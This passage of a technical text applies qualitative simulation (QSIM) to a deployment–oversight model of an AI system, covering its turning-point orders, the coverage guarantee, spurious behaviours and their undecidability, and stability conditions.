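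| Deployment rises, oversight falls | *D*″ > 0, so *D*′ cannot fall to zero | *R*″ > 0, so *R*′ can rise to zero | Oversight |

*D*′ and *R*′ could also reach zero together. The system would then be at a resting point, which it can approach but not reach in finite time.

### The graph and its exits

Only one order of turning points is possible, and it forms a cycle with three exits.

| Phase | Turning point that ends it | Next phase | Exits |
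|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | Deployment peaks as oversight passes HOLD | Deployment falls, oversight rises | Settling; saturation |
| Deployment falls, oversight rises | Oversight peaks | Both fall | None |
| Both fall | Deployment bottoms out as oversight drops past HOLD | Deployment rises, oversight falls | Settling; complete withdrawal |
| Deployment rises, oversight falls | Oversight bottoms out | Both rise | None |

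The system can settle only if the number of teams approaches HOLD. The number moves away from HOLD in two phases: when deployment falls and oversight rises, it is above HOLD and rising, and when deployment rises and oversight falls, it is below HOLD and falling. The system can therefore settle only in the other two phases, when deployment and oversight move in the same direction.

The last agency can give up the system only while use of the system and oversight are both falling. With no agencies using the system, no new audit teams form and existing ones lapse, so oversight cannot still be rising. The number of audit teams therefore starts to shrink before the last agency leaves. This result depends on teams lapsing, because otherwise oversight would never fall.

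Saturation needs a longer argument, because deployment also rises in the last phase of the table. A system that started from launch reaches that phase only after deployment has peaked. At that peak there were HOLD teams, and new teams were arriving faster than old ones lapsed. If deployment returned to the same level with fewer than HOLD teams, new teams would arrive as fast as before and fewer would lapse, so oversight would be growing again. Oversight must therefore stop falling before deployment regains its earlier peak, and so before it reaches SAT. This can fail from a different starting point. In the linear version with the weak response *q*(*D*) = 0.002*D*, a system that starts with 90 agencies and three teams reaches saturation while oversight is still falling.

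The cycle can repeat. QSIM labels each new peak and branches according to whether the next one is higher, lower or equal. Some branches, such as those with ever-growing swings, don't match any equation that fits the model.

All three exits occur in equations that fit the qualitative model. The next table uses the linear version and changes only the strength of the response to incidents.

| New teams per month | Course from launch |
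|---|---|
| 0.002*D* | Both rise until all 100 agencies have the system, after 63 months |
| 0.005*D* | Both rise and settle at 80 agencies and 4 teams, with no turning point |
| 0.04*D* | Deployment peaks at 17 agencies after 15 months and oversight at 5.2 teams after 24; deployment bottoms out at 8 agencies after 38 months and oversight at 3.6 teams after 47; smaller swings follow, and the system settles at 10 agencies and 4 teams |
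| 0.2*D* | Deployment peaks at 7 agencies after 6 months and oversight at 6.4 teams after 10; the last agency withdraws after 13 months |

### What follows without any number

If deployment peaks after launch, it does so before oversight peaks, whatever the strengths of the effects, and it recovers only after oversight has begun to ease. The signs of the effects don't determine whether deployment peaks at all. When it does, it shrinks for a time while governments are still adding audit teams. An observer might take the extra teams for an overreaction, or blame a collapse solely on the auditors. This overlap occurs in every swing in the model, including those that settle harmlessly.

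The model also implies that the number of audit teams is the same at every peak and trough in deployment, because deployment is level only when there are HOLD teams. In the third row of the table, there are four teams both after 15 months and after 38 months. This prediction depends heavily on demand being constant. If a recession cut demand, deployment could peak with any number of teams.

Biologists have observed the same order of turning points in living cells. The protein p53, which suppresses tumours, raises the level of another protein, Mdm2, which in turn lowers p53. The signs are those of deployment and oversight. Pigolotti, Krishna and Jensen, in *Oscillation patterns in negative feedback loops*, showed that a loop of this kind has four phases and only four possible moves between them, and that this also holds for swings that die out. In recordings of p53 and Mdm2 made with a fluorescence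 microscope, p53 peaked first, then Mdm2 peaked, then p53 bottomed out, then Mdm2 did. (The order was unclear in a couple of places.)

Pigolotti and colleagues also work backwards from an observed order of peaks and troughs to the loop that produced it. This would give a simple test of the deployment–oversight model that requires only the dates of the turning points. If the next turning point after a peak in deployment were a trough in oversight, the model would be wrong. The effects might run the other way, with deployment weakening oversight and oversight encouraging deployment, or the model might omit a time delay, an effect that reverses at high levels, or another loop.

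Their proof assumes that each quantity grows more slowly as it gets larger, which isn't true of deployment in this model. A later paper, *Symbolic dynamics of biological feedback networks* (Pigolotti, Krishna and Jensen, 2008), drops this assumption and covers networks of any shape. A quantity cannot peak while everything that raises it is rising and everything that lowers it is falling, and it cannot bottom out while the reverse is true. Applying this rule to deployment and oversight gives the same four moves as the simulation by hand.

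In larger networks the rule often allows several next moves. Pigolotti and colleagues compared two published models of a food chain in which lynx eat hares and hares eat grass. Both models have the same signs between species, but their peaks and troughs come in different orders. Each model's order stayed the same when the researchers changed its parameters by up to 50%. So if a modeller added a third quantity, such as public trust, to deployment and oversight, the signs might no longer determine a single order of turning points.

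## What the coverage guarantee proves

A list of possible outcomes gives little reassurance unless it is complete. Kuipers proved in 1986 that QSIM's output includes every real behaviour, a result now called the guaranteed coverage theorem.

### The theorem

If an ordinary differential equation and starting point match the qualitative model, and the equation has a solution, then at least one behaviour in QSIM's output matches that solution. A single run therefore covers infinitely many equations, including equations that nobody has written down.

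A solution matches a behaviour if we can assign an actual time to each of the behaviour's time points and an actual number to each landmark, keeping their order, so that every variable always has the position and direction the behaviour specifies. For example, the linear version of the deployment–oversight model with 0.04*D* new teams a month matches the behaviour with repeated swings if we set HOLD to 4 teams and the first four turning points to 15, 24, 38 and 47 months.

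The theorem covers only solutions that Kuipers calls reasonable, meaning that they vary smoothly and change direction only finitely many times in any finite period. This excludes a function like *t*² sin(1/*t*), which changes direction infinitely often near zero.

The theorem also covers only the "pure" algorithm, without rules of thumb. A user can tell QSIM to delete every state in which a quantity becomes infinite, because in a physical system something would break first. That may be sensible, but the guarantee no longer applies to the shortened output. It is also lost if a modeller deletes complete withdrawal on the grounds that no successful product has ever lost all its customers. The guarantee applies only to the model, so if the real system works differently, real events can fall outside the output.

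### Why no real behaviour gets lost

The proof follows a real solution through the algorithm. The first qualitative state describes the solution because both have the same starting point. Suppose a path in the tree matches the solution up to some state. Each variable in the solution changes smoothly, so its next value is among those the successor rules allow. QSIM therefore lists the real next state, along with many impossible ones.

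The rest of the cycle only deletes values that violate a constraint or that cannot satisfy two constraints together. The real next state remains, because the solution satisfies every constraint at once. It therefore ends up in the tree, and the same argument applies to the state after it.

A deletion in the deployment–oversight model shows why this is safe. The first equation is netD + *P* = *G*, where netD is the growth of deployment, *P* is the restraint from audit teams and *G* is demand. The landmarks p1 and g1 satisfy 0 + p1 = g1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

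$$\text{netD} + (P - p_1) = G - g_1$$

*G* always equals g1, so the right side is zero, and netD must be negative whenever *P* is above p1. QSIM can therefore delete every state in which deployment grows with more than HOLD teams. The subtraction is valid for every matching equation, so the deletion cannot remove a real solution.

The proof does not require the filters to catch every impossible state. A weak filter makes the output longer, but the guarantee still holds. Researchers can also add filters if they prove that each one removes only impossible behaviours.

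### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers in this field call the coverage guarantee soundness. Kuipers (1993) wrote that the 1986 article proved "the soundness and incompleteness of QSIM". Readers who know these words from logic may expect them the other way round. In logic, a method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every truth. If each behaviour in the output were a separate claim that it can happen, a sound program would list only real behaviours and a complete one would list all of them.

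The field's use of "sound" and "incomplete" makes sense if the program's whole output is read as a single claim. In *Reasoning in Logic about Continuous Systems*, Kuipers and Shults (1994) write that claim as an implication: if the model and the starting state hold, then one of the listed behaviours happens. The implication is false only if the model and starting state allow a behaviour that is not on the list. A program that never misses a real behaviour is therefore sound, because it never proves a false claim. A spurious behaviour adds an unnecessary alternative to the list. The claim is still true, but the program is incomplete because it failed to prove the shorter list, which is also true.

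Yılmaz and Say define a complete simulator as one in which every listed behaviour matches a solution of at least one equation that fits the model. They report a proof that no simulator using QSIM's full language can be both sound and complete. Kuipers's encyclopedia article instead uses "complete" in the everyday sense that nothing is missing when it calls QSIM's output a "provably complete set of possible behaviors".

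### What follows from the output

The output is guaranteed to include every real behaviour, so a statement that is true of every behaviour in the output is true of every real one. But the output may also include spurious behaviours, so an event that occurs in only some of the listed behaviours may never occur in a real one.

| Claim about the deployment–oversight model, starting from launch | In the output | Conclusion |
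|---|---|---|
| Oversight never falls before deployment has fallen | True of every behaviour | Proved for every matching equation |
| Oversight can fall first | True of no behaviour | Impossible |
| Deployment never returns to zero | False of some behaviours | Undecided |
| Deployment can return to zero | True of some behaviours | Undecided |

Yılmaz and Say describe how engineers can use this guarantee. If a catastrophic failure is absent from the simulation's output, the design cannot fail in that way as long as the model is right, but the design may still be safe if the failure does appear. The guarantee also helps with diagnosis, because a machine that does something outside the output cannot be working as the model describes.

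This makes the method better at ruling out dangers in an AI deployment than at identifying real ones. Someone who reads every entry in the output as a warning will sometimes prepare for events that no matching equation can produce.

### Checking claims with temporal logic

A large output is hard to check by eye. *Proving properties of continuous systems* (Shults and Kuipers, 1997) describes a program called TL that checks it automatically. The user states a claim in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "before". The version used in TL, CTL*, also has "necessarily", for claims about every path through the output, and "possibly", for claims about at least one path.

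In TL's notation, the first claim in the table looks like this:

```
(necessarily
  (before (qval D ((0 SAT) dec))
          (qval R ((0 inf) dec))))
```

The two inner lines describe deployment falling and oversight falling. "Before" holds if deployment falls earlier than oversight, or if oversight never falls. The hand simulation already confirmed this claim, since oversight could peak only after deployment had started to fall.

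Shults and Kuipers proved that when TL confirms a "necessarily" claim of this kind, the claim holds for every reasonable solution of every matching equation. One of their examples is a weight on a frictionless spring, modeled only as pulling harder the further it stretches. They used TL to prove that the weight never comes to rest and passes the midpoint infinitely often in both directions. The proof covers every such spring, whatever the exact relation between stretch and force.

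The result requires a closed output, in which every branch ends at rest, in a repeated state or by leaving the model's range. If QSIM runs out of memory first, a real solution may continue beyond the point where its branch was cut off. The deployment–oversight model has this problem when QSIM creates a landmark for every new peak, because there can always be another one. Shults and Kuipers describe how to avoid this by having QSIM create no new landmarks and treat a state as a repeat if every variable has the same position and direction as before, even if the exact values differ. Every model then has a finite, closed output.

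The drawback is that QSIM can no longer compare one peak with the next. The table of four phases and their exits is an output of this kind, so it is enough to prove that oversight never falls first, but it cannot show whether each peak in deployment is lower than the last.

In TL, "eventually" includes states that the system only approaches as time goes to infinity. A proof that deployment eventually settles would therefore not show that it settles within a decade, or that it ever fully settles. The user can require the event to happen in finite time, but this still sets no deadline.

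### Showing that an outcome can happen

One equation that matches the model and produces an outcome is enough to show that the outcome is possible. Such an equation is called a witness. The linear versions of the deployment–oversight model are a good place to look for one, because their solutions have exact formulas.

Choose units for agencies, teams and time so that demand *G* and the slopes of *p* and *q* all equal 1. Every linear version can be put in this form, which leaves only SAT and the slope of the lapsing function, *s*′, to choose. The equations are then *D*′ = 1 − *R* and *R*′ = *D* − *s*′*R*. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

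$$D'' + s' D' + D = s'$$

If *s*′ = 2 and both quantities start at zero, the solution is

$$D = 2 - (2+t)\,e^{-t}, \qquad R = 1 - (1+t)\,e^{-t}$$

In the earlier version with 0.005*D* new teams a month, deployment changes at a rate of (1 + *t*)*e*^(−*t*) and oversight at a rate of *te*^(−*t*), with deployment measured in units of 40 agencies, oversight in units of 4 teams and time in units of 20 months. Both rates are positive at all times after launch, so deployment rises towards 2 and oversight towards 1, and neither ever falls.

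If *s*′ = 0.1, teams last much longer and the outcome is different:

$$D \approx 0.1 + e^{-0.05t}\,(0.996\sin 0.999t - 0.1\cos 0.999t)$$

Deployment peaks at 1.02 at *t* = 1.6. Oversight keeps growing until *t* = 3.1, when there are almost twice as many teams as are needed to keep deployment steady. Deployment reaches zero at about *t* = 3.4. This equation is therefore a witness for complete withdrawal, as is the earlier version with 0.2*D* new teams a month. In the version with 0.04*D* new teams a month, complete withdrawal would happen if teams lapsed at 1.4% a month instead of 10%, and the last agency would withdraw after two years.

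These two equations are enough to produce all five ways in which the first phase can end, because SAT can be any positive number.

| End of the first phase | *s*′ | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Settles below saturation | 2 | 3 |
| Settles exactly at saturation | 2 | 2 |
| Saturation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Peaks below saturation | 0.1 | 3 |
| Peaks exactly at saturation | 0.1 | The height of the peak, about 1.02 |

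Linear equations cannot serve as witnesses for every behavior in QSIM's output, however. If SAT is high enough not to interfere, deployment can follow only three courses from launch. It settles without reversing direction if *s*′ is at least 2, settles through endless shrinking swings if *s*′ is between about 0.38 and 2, and returns to zero if *s*′ is lower. QSIM's output also includes a single overshoot followed by a smooth return to rest, which matches none of the three.

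Shults and Kuipers had the same difficulty with a spring slowed by friction. With linear functions, the weight either swings forever or returns to rest without repeated swings. QSIM's output also includes a case where the weight swings a few times and then returns smoothly. Shults and Kuipers point out that some nonlinear functions produce this behavior, because the weight can swing when it is far from rest but not when it is close.

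The same method works for deployment and oversight. If *G* and the slopes of *p* and *q* stay at 1, and the lapsing function has a slope of 3 between *R* = 0.8 and *R* = 1.2 and 0.1 everywhere else, deployment peaks at about 1.03, falls, and settles at 0.68 without turning again. Someone who had tried only linear equations might have dismissed this behaviour as spurious. Rounding off the lapsing function's corners makes it smooth and barely changes the result.

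Shults and Kuipers call a closed output complete if every behaviour in it has a witness. When an output is complete, TL's "possibly" claims also hold for real solutions. Finding a witness for every behaviour in a large output is a lot of work, but a person deciding about deployment usually needs witnesses only for the few outcomes that would change the decision.

Finding even one equation that matches the model is useful, because it shows that the model is consistent. If no equation matches, the theorem is trivially true because there are no real solutions to miss, and every "necessarily" claim is trivially true as well. Kuipers therefore recommends finding an equation that fits a hand-built model. If the model is consistent and QSIM lists only one behaviour, that behaviour must be real. For example, when someone adds water to one side of a U-shaped vessel, QSIM predicts only that the level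 falls on that side and rises on the other until they balance, whatever the shape of the two sides.

### Bounds from both sides

QSIM's output contains every real outcome, and any outcome with a witness is real, so the output and the witnesses bound the real outcomes from opposite sides. A modeller can first check which feared or hoped-for events the output excludes, then look for witnesses to the rest. One way to find witnesses is to simulate many parameter values, as She and colleagues did for predictive policing. Each run whose equation fits the model shows that its outcome is possible, but no number of runs can rule out other outcomes.

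In the deployment–oversight model, saturation, settling and complete withdrawal all have witnesses, so further reasoning from the same signs cannot remove any of them from the envelope. Ruling out withdrawal requires more information, such as how quickly audit teams lapse.

Other behaviours stay in the gap between the two bounds. When QSIM labels the peaks, its output includes swings that repeat forever at exactly the same size. No linear version of the model produces them, because lapsing makes the swings shrink. But a nonlinear version might, and a failed search for a witness doesn't prove that none exists, so these swings stay in the envelope until someone proves that no matching equation can produce them.

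## Spurious behaviours and why they cannot all be removed

Early researchers, including Kuipers, hoped that qualitative simulation would list every real behaviour and nothing else. But the 1986 article that proved the coverage guarantee also contained a counterexample, a weight sliding on a frictionless surface at the end of a spring. The weight's swings are all the same size, but QSIM also predicts swings that grow in some periods and shrink in others. This example became so standard that Struss (1988) called it the "Tweety of qualitative physics", after the bird in logicians' stock puzzles.

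Kuipers starts the weight at its midpoint with some initial speed, and QSIM follows it through most of a cycle without branching. As the weight returns to the midpoint, its speed climbs back towards the initial speed, and no rule determines whether it reaches the midpoint or that speed first. The swings have shrunk if it reaches the midpoint first and grown if it reaches the speed first. QSIM lists both cases, along with the case where it reaches them together, and the same branching recurs in every later cycle. After ten cycles there are 1,024 different sequences of growing and shrinking, all of them spurious.

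Every step in these sequences is possible on its own, so a filter that checks one step at a time cannot remove them. A numerical simulation also works step by step, but its values for position and speed determine the weight's energy, so the energy carries over from each state to the next. A qualitative state such as "right of the midpoint and moving left" is consistent with any amount of energy.

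### A quantity that never changes

The deployment–oversight model produces the same error if oversight lapses at a constant rate *c*, perhaps because a fixed number of audit contracts expire each month:

$$D' = G - p(R), \qquad R' = q(D) - c$$

This version makes sense only while the number of teams is above zero, so suppose it starts at a peak in deployment, when the number of teams is at HOLD and oversight is still rising. Deployment falls, bottoms out and recovers. In the last phase of the cycle, deployment is rising towards its old peak while the number of teams is rising towards HOLD. The signs don't determine which reaches its value first, so QSIM predicts three possible outcomes, in which the new peak is lower than, equal to or higher than the old one.

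A calculation shows that only the equal peak is possible. Write *R*\* for HOLD and *D*\* for the level of deployment at which new teams exactly replace the ones that lapse, so that *q*(*D*\*) = *c*. Then define

$$V = \int_{D^*}^{D} (q(u) - c)\,du + \int_{R^*}^{R} (p(w) - G)\,dw$$

By the chain rule, *V* changes at the rate

$$V' = (q(D)-c)\,D' + (p(R)-G)\,R' = (q(D)-c)(G-p(R)) + (p(R)-G)(q(D)-c) = 0$$

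At every peak in deployment, the number of teams equals HOLD, so the second integral is zero. The first integral is larger for a higher peak, and *V* never changes, so all peaks have the same height, whatever the functions *p* and *q* are. For example, the linear version gains 0.04*D* teams a month and loses a constant 0.4. If it starts with 15 agencies and 4 teams, deployment swings between 5 and 15 agencies and peaks every 44 months.

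*V* plays the same role as energy does for the spring. Kuipers used the spring's total energy to prove that its swings are all equal. He also found that if the modeller adds conservation of energy to the constraints, QSIM predicts only the correct behaviour. The conservation law follows from the original equation, but Kuipers saw no clear way for a program to derive such a law for an arbitrary mechanism.

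### Shrinking swings in the full model

In the original model, lapsing depends on the number of teams. *D*\* is now the level at which *q*(*D*\*) = *s*(*R*\*), and *s*(*R*\*) replaces *c* in the definition of *V*. Such a level exists whenever deployment peaks with oversight still rising, because *q* is above *s*(*R*\*) at the peak and zero when there is no deployment. Since *G* = *p*(*R*\*), the rate of change is

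$$V' = (p(R)-G)\big[(q(D)-s(R)) - (q(D)-s(R^*))\big] = -(p(R)-p(R^*))(s(R)-s(R^*))$$

Both *p* and *s* increase with the number of teams, so the two brackets in the last expression always have the same sign. *V* therefore falls whenever the number of teams differs from HOLD, and it never rises. Each peak in deployment must be lower than the one before, and each trough higher. Swings that stay the same size or grow are therefore spurious in this model.

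*V* also limits when the system can leave its range. For any level of deployment, *V* is smallest when there are exactly HOLD teams. If deployment bottoms out above zero, *V* is already lower than it would be with no agencies and any number of teams. Since *V* cannot rise, complete withdrawal is then impossible. Similarly, once deployment has peaked below SAT, it can never reach saturation. A system that starts from launch can therefore reach saturation only during its first rise and complete withdrawal only during its first fall. The table of four phases allows both exits in every cycle, so it contains spurious paths even though it doesn't record how one peak compares with the next.

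In the linear version with 0.04*D* new teams a month, *V* is 6 at launch, 0.93 at the first peak, 0.09 at the next trough and 0.008 at the second peak. Complete withdrawal requires *V* to be at least 2, so in this version it is impossible from the first peak onwards.

### Turning a proof into a filter

A proof that a type of behaviour is spurious also provides a filter for removing it. In the deployment–oversight model, the filter would delete every behaviour in which a peak is at least as high as an earlier one. This preserves the coverage guarantee because the proof holds for every equation that matches the model. Yılmaz and Say therefore regard each newly discovered class of spurious behaviour as good news for users, since it can then be filtered out. Their example is the kinetic energy constraint, which Fouché and Kuipers published in 1992 to remove the impossible swings of the spring.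 Fouche (1990) reports that with techniques of this kind QSIM could derive important properties of industrial systems, though it still gave no results about long-run behaviour.

Mathematicians call a quantity like *V*, which never increases along any solution, a Lyapunov function. De Jong lists filters based on such functions among several that check a whole sequence of states. Another of these filters relies on the fact that a system's path cannot cross itself. On a plot of deployment against oversight, the equations give one direction of travel at each point. A path that spiralled outwards in one cycle and inwards in the next would have to cross itself, so mixed swings are impossible in any model with two accumulating quantities and constant parameters. This filter doesn't need *V*, but it can't determine whether the swings grow or shrink. It also stops working when the model has a third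 accumulating quantity, because a path in three dimensions can pass over itself without crossing.

A filter is valid only for the models its proof covers. Suppose a given number of audit teams becomes less effective when there are more agencies to watch, so that restraint is 7.5*R*/(*D* + 5) instead of 0.5*R*. The other functions stay as they were in the linear version with 0.04*D* new teams a month. The resting point is still 10 agencies and 4 teams, but a small swing around it now grows almost fourfold with each cycle. The new model does produce these growing swings, so a filter carried over from the original would wrongly delete them.

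Some filters are safe only under certain conditions. De Jong describes an upper water tank that drains into a lower one. When the net flow into the lower tank reaches its maximum, QSIM allows it to fall, hold steady or rise again, although in a linear system the second derivative shows that it must fall. Kuipers and colleagues turned this reasoning into a filter, but the filter preserves the coverage guarantee only under an extra assumption, which linear functions satisfy. A modeller who uses it without checking that assumption may lose a real behaviour.

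### Other known sources

Spurious behaviours also arise when a variable appears more than once in an equation. The patrol equation contains the factor *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is region B's share of the patrols. If the modeller writes this factor as *x* − *x*², QSIM subtracts one positive number from another and cannot determine the sign of the result. It then predicts that B's share may fall even though B has more crime. If the modeller keeps the form *x*(1 − *x*), QSIM multiplies two positive numbers and gets a positive result. De Jong gives a similar example, in which the force of a spring has the wrong sign in one version of the equation but not in another. Choosing a better form of an equation can therefore prevent some spurious behaviours.

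Yılmaz and Say survey three further sources:

- **Correspondences.** QSIM records that values occurred together only if every variable in the constraint was at a landmark at the time. If one of them was between landmarks, later steps cannot use the information. Say and Kuru (1993) extended the records to cover such cases.
- **Limits.** Suppose the deployment–oversight model also tracked new audit teams per agency, *q*(*D*)/*D*. At launch this is zero divided by zero, and any starting value satisfies the multiplication constraint. L'Hôpital's rule, which finds the limit of such a ratio from the slopes of its two parts, allows only one value, the slope of *q* at zero. Say added a filter based on this rule in 1998.
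- **Durations.** A quantity that changes at a constant rate works like a clock, because the distance it covers shows how long a phase lasted. If one such quantity implies that the first phase was longer than the second and another implies the reverse, the behaviour is impossible. The original QSIM doesn't make this comparison.

### Why no program can remove them all

Say and Akın proved in 2003 that no set of filters can remove every spurious behaviour from a simulator that keeps the coverage guarantee and accepts QSIM's full language. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to determine whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 25 has the solution 3 and 4, while 4*x* + 6*y* = 3 has none because the left side is always even. A program can try one set of whole numbers after another, but if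 no solution exists it will search forever. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no program can give the right answer for every equation.

Say and Akın showed how to turn any such equation into a qualitative model. Yılmaz (2005), in *Computability-Theoretic Limitations of Qualitative Simulation*, sets out the construction, which has four main steps:

1. Define the whole numbers. If *A* is not zero and *A* × *B* = *A*, then *B* must be 1. Adding *B* to itself gives 2, and so on.
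2. Build the polynomial. Each unknown becomes a constant variable with no specified value, and addition and multiplication constraints combine these variables into the polynomial *P*.
3. Restrict the unknowns to whole numbers. The sine of π*x* is zero only if *x* is a whole number. The model therefore computes this sine for each unknown and adds the squares of all the sines to *P*². Call the total *E*.
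4. Start the model with *E* equal to zero. A sum of squares is zero only if every part of it is zero, so this starting state is consistent only if whole numbers solve the equation.

QSIM's language includes neither π nor the sine, but a modeller can construct both. The arctangent function levels off at π/2, which gives π, and a model that switches between sets of constraints can produce the sine piece by piece.

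A simulator that was both sound and complete would accept at least one starting state if the equation had a solution and reject every starting state if it had none. It would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such simulator exists. A sound simulator must keep any behaviour it cannot refute, so for some equations with no solution it will list impossible behaviours.

Yılmaz calls these behaviours ineradicable and stresses that the theorem shows only that they exist, not which ones they are. If someone proved that a particular behaviour was spurious, they could add the proof as a filter, but the improved program would still fail to remove others.

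### How little the problem requires

Yılmaz and Say then asked whether a simpler modelling language would avoid the problem. They found that very small sets of constraints are enough to cause it.

| Constraints allowed | Further limits on the models |
|---|---|
| add, constant | None |
| add, mult, constant | Every variable starts at an exactly known number, and none is ever negative |
| add, constant, d/dt | No variable jumps when the model changes to another set of constraints |
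| add, mult, constant, d/dt | One set of constraints applies throughout |

The first three rows rely on models that switch between sets of constraints, as the deployment–oversight model would if it continued after saturation. With switching, a qualitative model can encode a computer program. Each instruction has its own set of constraints, and a clock variable triggers the move to the next instruction. The set for the end of the program is contradictory because it requires a variable fixed at a positive value to equal zero. The starting state is therefore consistent only if the program runs forever. No method can determine for every program whether it runs forever, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

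The last row needs no switching. Yılmaz and Say represent each unknown in a polynomial by an oscillator whose frequency equals the unknown, and start all the oscillators together. A reference oscillator with frequency 1 first returns to zero after a time of π. The others are at zero then only if their frequencies are whole numbers, and a further constraint makes the model inconsistent if any frequency is not a whole number.

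None of the four rows includes M+ or M-, so the problem doesn't come from leaving functions unspecified. It remains even if the modeller supplies exact starting values. Yılmaz and Say add that their proofs also apply to simulators that extend QSIM with numerical information.

### Predictions that other programs can refute

A weaker goal would be a single simulator that removes every provably spurious behaviour. In *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away*, Taşdemir and Say show that this is also impossible for a sound simulator that meets two reasonable requirements. It must start printing an answer within a finite time and never retract anything it has printed.

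For any such simulator *Q*, one can construct a model that contains a copy of *Q* and runs it on the model's own description. The model finishes normally if the copy rejects it as inconsistent, and reaches a contradiction if the copy accepts it.

If *Q* rejects this model, the copy does too, so the model finishes normally and is consistent, and *Q* has missed a real behaviour. A sound simulator cannot do that, so *Q* must accept the model. The model then reaches a contradiction, so the behaviour *Q* has started to print is spurious. A different simulator can detect this by following the model to the contradiction. Even a programmer who anticipated this could not fix *Q*, because rejecting the model would make it consistent. Taşdemir and Say compare the argument with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a sentence that states its own unprovability.

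QSIM doesn't always meet the second requirement. It can delete a long branch after finding that every continuation is impossible, so a version that prints states as it goes may print some that it later deletes. Printing states only after the simulation ends avoids this, but some simulations never end.

Running time is a further limit. Taşdemir and Say describe models that contain no self-reference but whose inconsistency takes exponentially long to detect. A simulator with a practical time limit must print spurious behaviours for infinitely many of these models, even though a slower program could rule those behaviours out.

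### What this means for an outcome envelope

The theorems leave the coverage guarantee intact, so spurious behaviours make an envelope wider than necessary but not wrong. For example, the output initially allowed deployment to peak, recover and then reach saturation. Calculating *V* ruled out that sequence and narrowed the envelope.

The theorems rule out a general procedure for tightening every envelope as far as possible. For some models, the search for a witness and the search for a proof of impossibility will both fail, however long they run.

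Small social models are unlikely to run into this limit, even though any model with products and rates of change fits the last row of the table. The theorems are about methods that must work for every model, and a particular model may be easy. The hard models encode exact whole numbers, long polynomials or entire computer programs. Yılmaz and Say remark that nobody with such precise knowledge would use a qualitative simulator, and Taşdemir and Say concede that a sensible user would not normally submit their models. According to Yılmaz and Say, users in practice are bothered by the occasional spurious behaviour that a better filter would remove.

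For a model of AI deployment, the more likely difficulty is that nobody finds the right *V*. The *V* above works because restraint and lapsing depend only on the number of teams, and the response to incidents depends only on deployment. Adding a third quantity, such as public trust, could break that pattern, and there is no general method for finding another *V*. De Jong adds that QSIM's design makes such proofs harder to automate, because splitting an equation into separate constraints interferes with the algebra. The modeller may have to work from the original equations by hand.

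In the deployment–oversight model, where *V* is known, the behaviours that remain from launch are saturation on the first rise, withdrawal on the first fall, and settling with or without shrinking oscillations. Each has a witness, so no filter can remove it, and any remaining width in the bounds comes from outcomes that are possible.

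## When many outcomes are really possible

Swings shrink in the deployment–oversight model partly because demand adds agencies at a constant rate. In practice, demand may grow with the number of agencies that already use the system, because agencies copy their neighbours and staff who know the software take it to their next job. Suppose demand is an increasing function *g* of deployment:

$$D' = g(D) - p(R), \qquad R' = q(D) - s(R)$$

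The balancing loop through oversight now competes with a reinforcing loop, in which more deployment leads to faster growth in deployment. This undermines the proof that swings must shrink. For the new model, the same calculation of *V* gives

$$V' = (q(D)-q(D^*))(g(D)-g(D^*)) - (p(R)-p(R^*))(s(R)-s(R^*))$$

Neither product is ever negative, so the first raises *V* and the second lowers it. The signs don't determine which product is larger. This shows only that the old proof fails. To show that swings can grow, we need a witness, meaning a specific case in which they do.

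### The trace and determinant test

A standard test shows what happens after a small disturbance at a resting point. Write *d* and *r* for the deviations of deployment and oversight from that point, and *g*′, *p*′, *q*′ and *s*′ for the slopes of the four functions there. For small deviations,

$$d' = g'd - p'r, \qquad r' = q'd - s'r$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

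$$d'' = (g'-s')\,d' - (p'q'-g's')\,d$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. Mathematicians call *g*′ − *s*′ the trace and *p*′*q*′ − *g*′*s*′ the determinant. A positive determinant pulls deployment back towards rest, as a spring would, and a negative one pushes it away. A negative trace works like friction, while a positive one feeds the motion. The disturbance dies out if the trace is negative and the determinant positive. It grows if the trace is positive or the determinant negative. (If either is exactly zero, the slopes alone may not settle the question.)

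With constant demand, *g*′ is zero, so the trace is −*s*′ and the determinant is *p*′*q*′. The resting point is therefore stable however strong the effects are. With self-reinforcing demand, the trace and the determinant are each a difference between positive numbers, so each can be positive or negative.

The next table shows three linear versions of the new model. In all three, each extra audit team blocks 0.4 agencies a month (*p*′ = 0.4), each extra agency brings in 0.6 teams a month (*q*′ = 0.6), and the system has an equilibrium at 10 agencies.

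| Demand *g*(*D*) | *g*′ | *s*′ | Trace | Determinant | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 + 0.2*D* | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.14 | Damped swings |
| 4 + 0.4*D* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | Growing swings |
| 0.6*D* − 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.06 | Runaway or collapse |

Suppose one more agency adopts the system while it is at rest. In both versions, deployment then swings with a period of about 18 months. Each swing is 6% as large as the one before in the damped version, and two and a half times as large in the growing version. In the growing version, deployment peaks at about 12, 14 and 20 agencies, and the last agency withdraws after 46 months. With constant demand, withdrawal after the first fall is impossible.

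In the version with a negative determinant, adding one agency leads all 100 to adopt the system in 13 months. If one agency leaves instead, the rest leave within about six months. Demand in this version is negative when fewer than two agencies use the system, so the company would need a few pilot customers to start.

All three equations fit the same QDE. Growing swings were spurious in the original model, but here specific equations that fit the QDE produce growing swings, runaway and collapse.

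### Two orderings that restore stability

The resting point is stable if two orderings hold:

$$g' < s' \qquad \text{and} \qquad g' < \frac{p'q'}{s'}$$

The first ordering makes the trace negative, and the second makes the determinant positive. One more agency brings in *q*′ teams a month until lapsing offsets them, which leaves *q*′/*s*′ extra teams. Each of these blocks *p*′ agencies a month, so the extra restraint eventually reaches *p*′*q*′/*s*′. If that is smaller than the extra demand the agency creates, oversight can never catch up. The first ordering concerns timing. Teams that lapse slowly stay in place long after deployment has fallen, and deployment then overshoots in both directions.

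Whether faster lapsing helps or hurts therefore depends on the ordering. In the growing version, the resting point becomes stable if *s*′ is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the runaway version, *s*′ would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4, which is impossible, so changing how long audit teams last cannot stabilise the system. Stabilising it would require making the teams more effective or setting them up faster.

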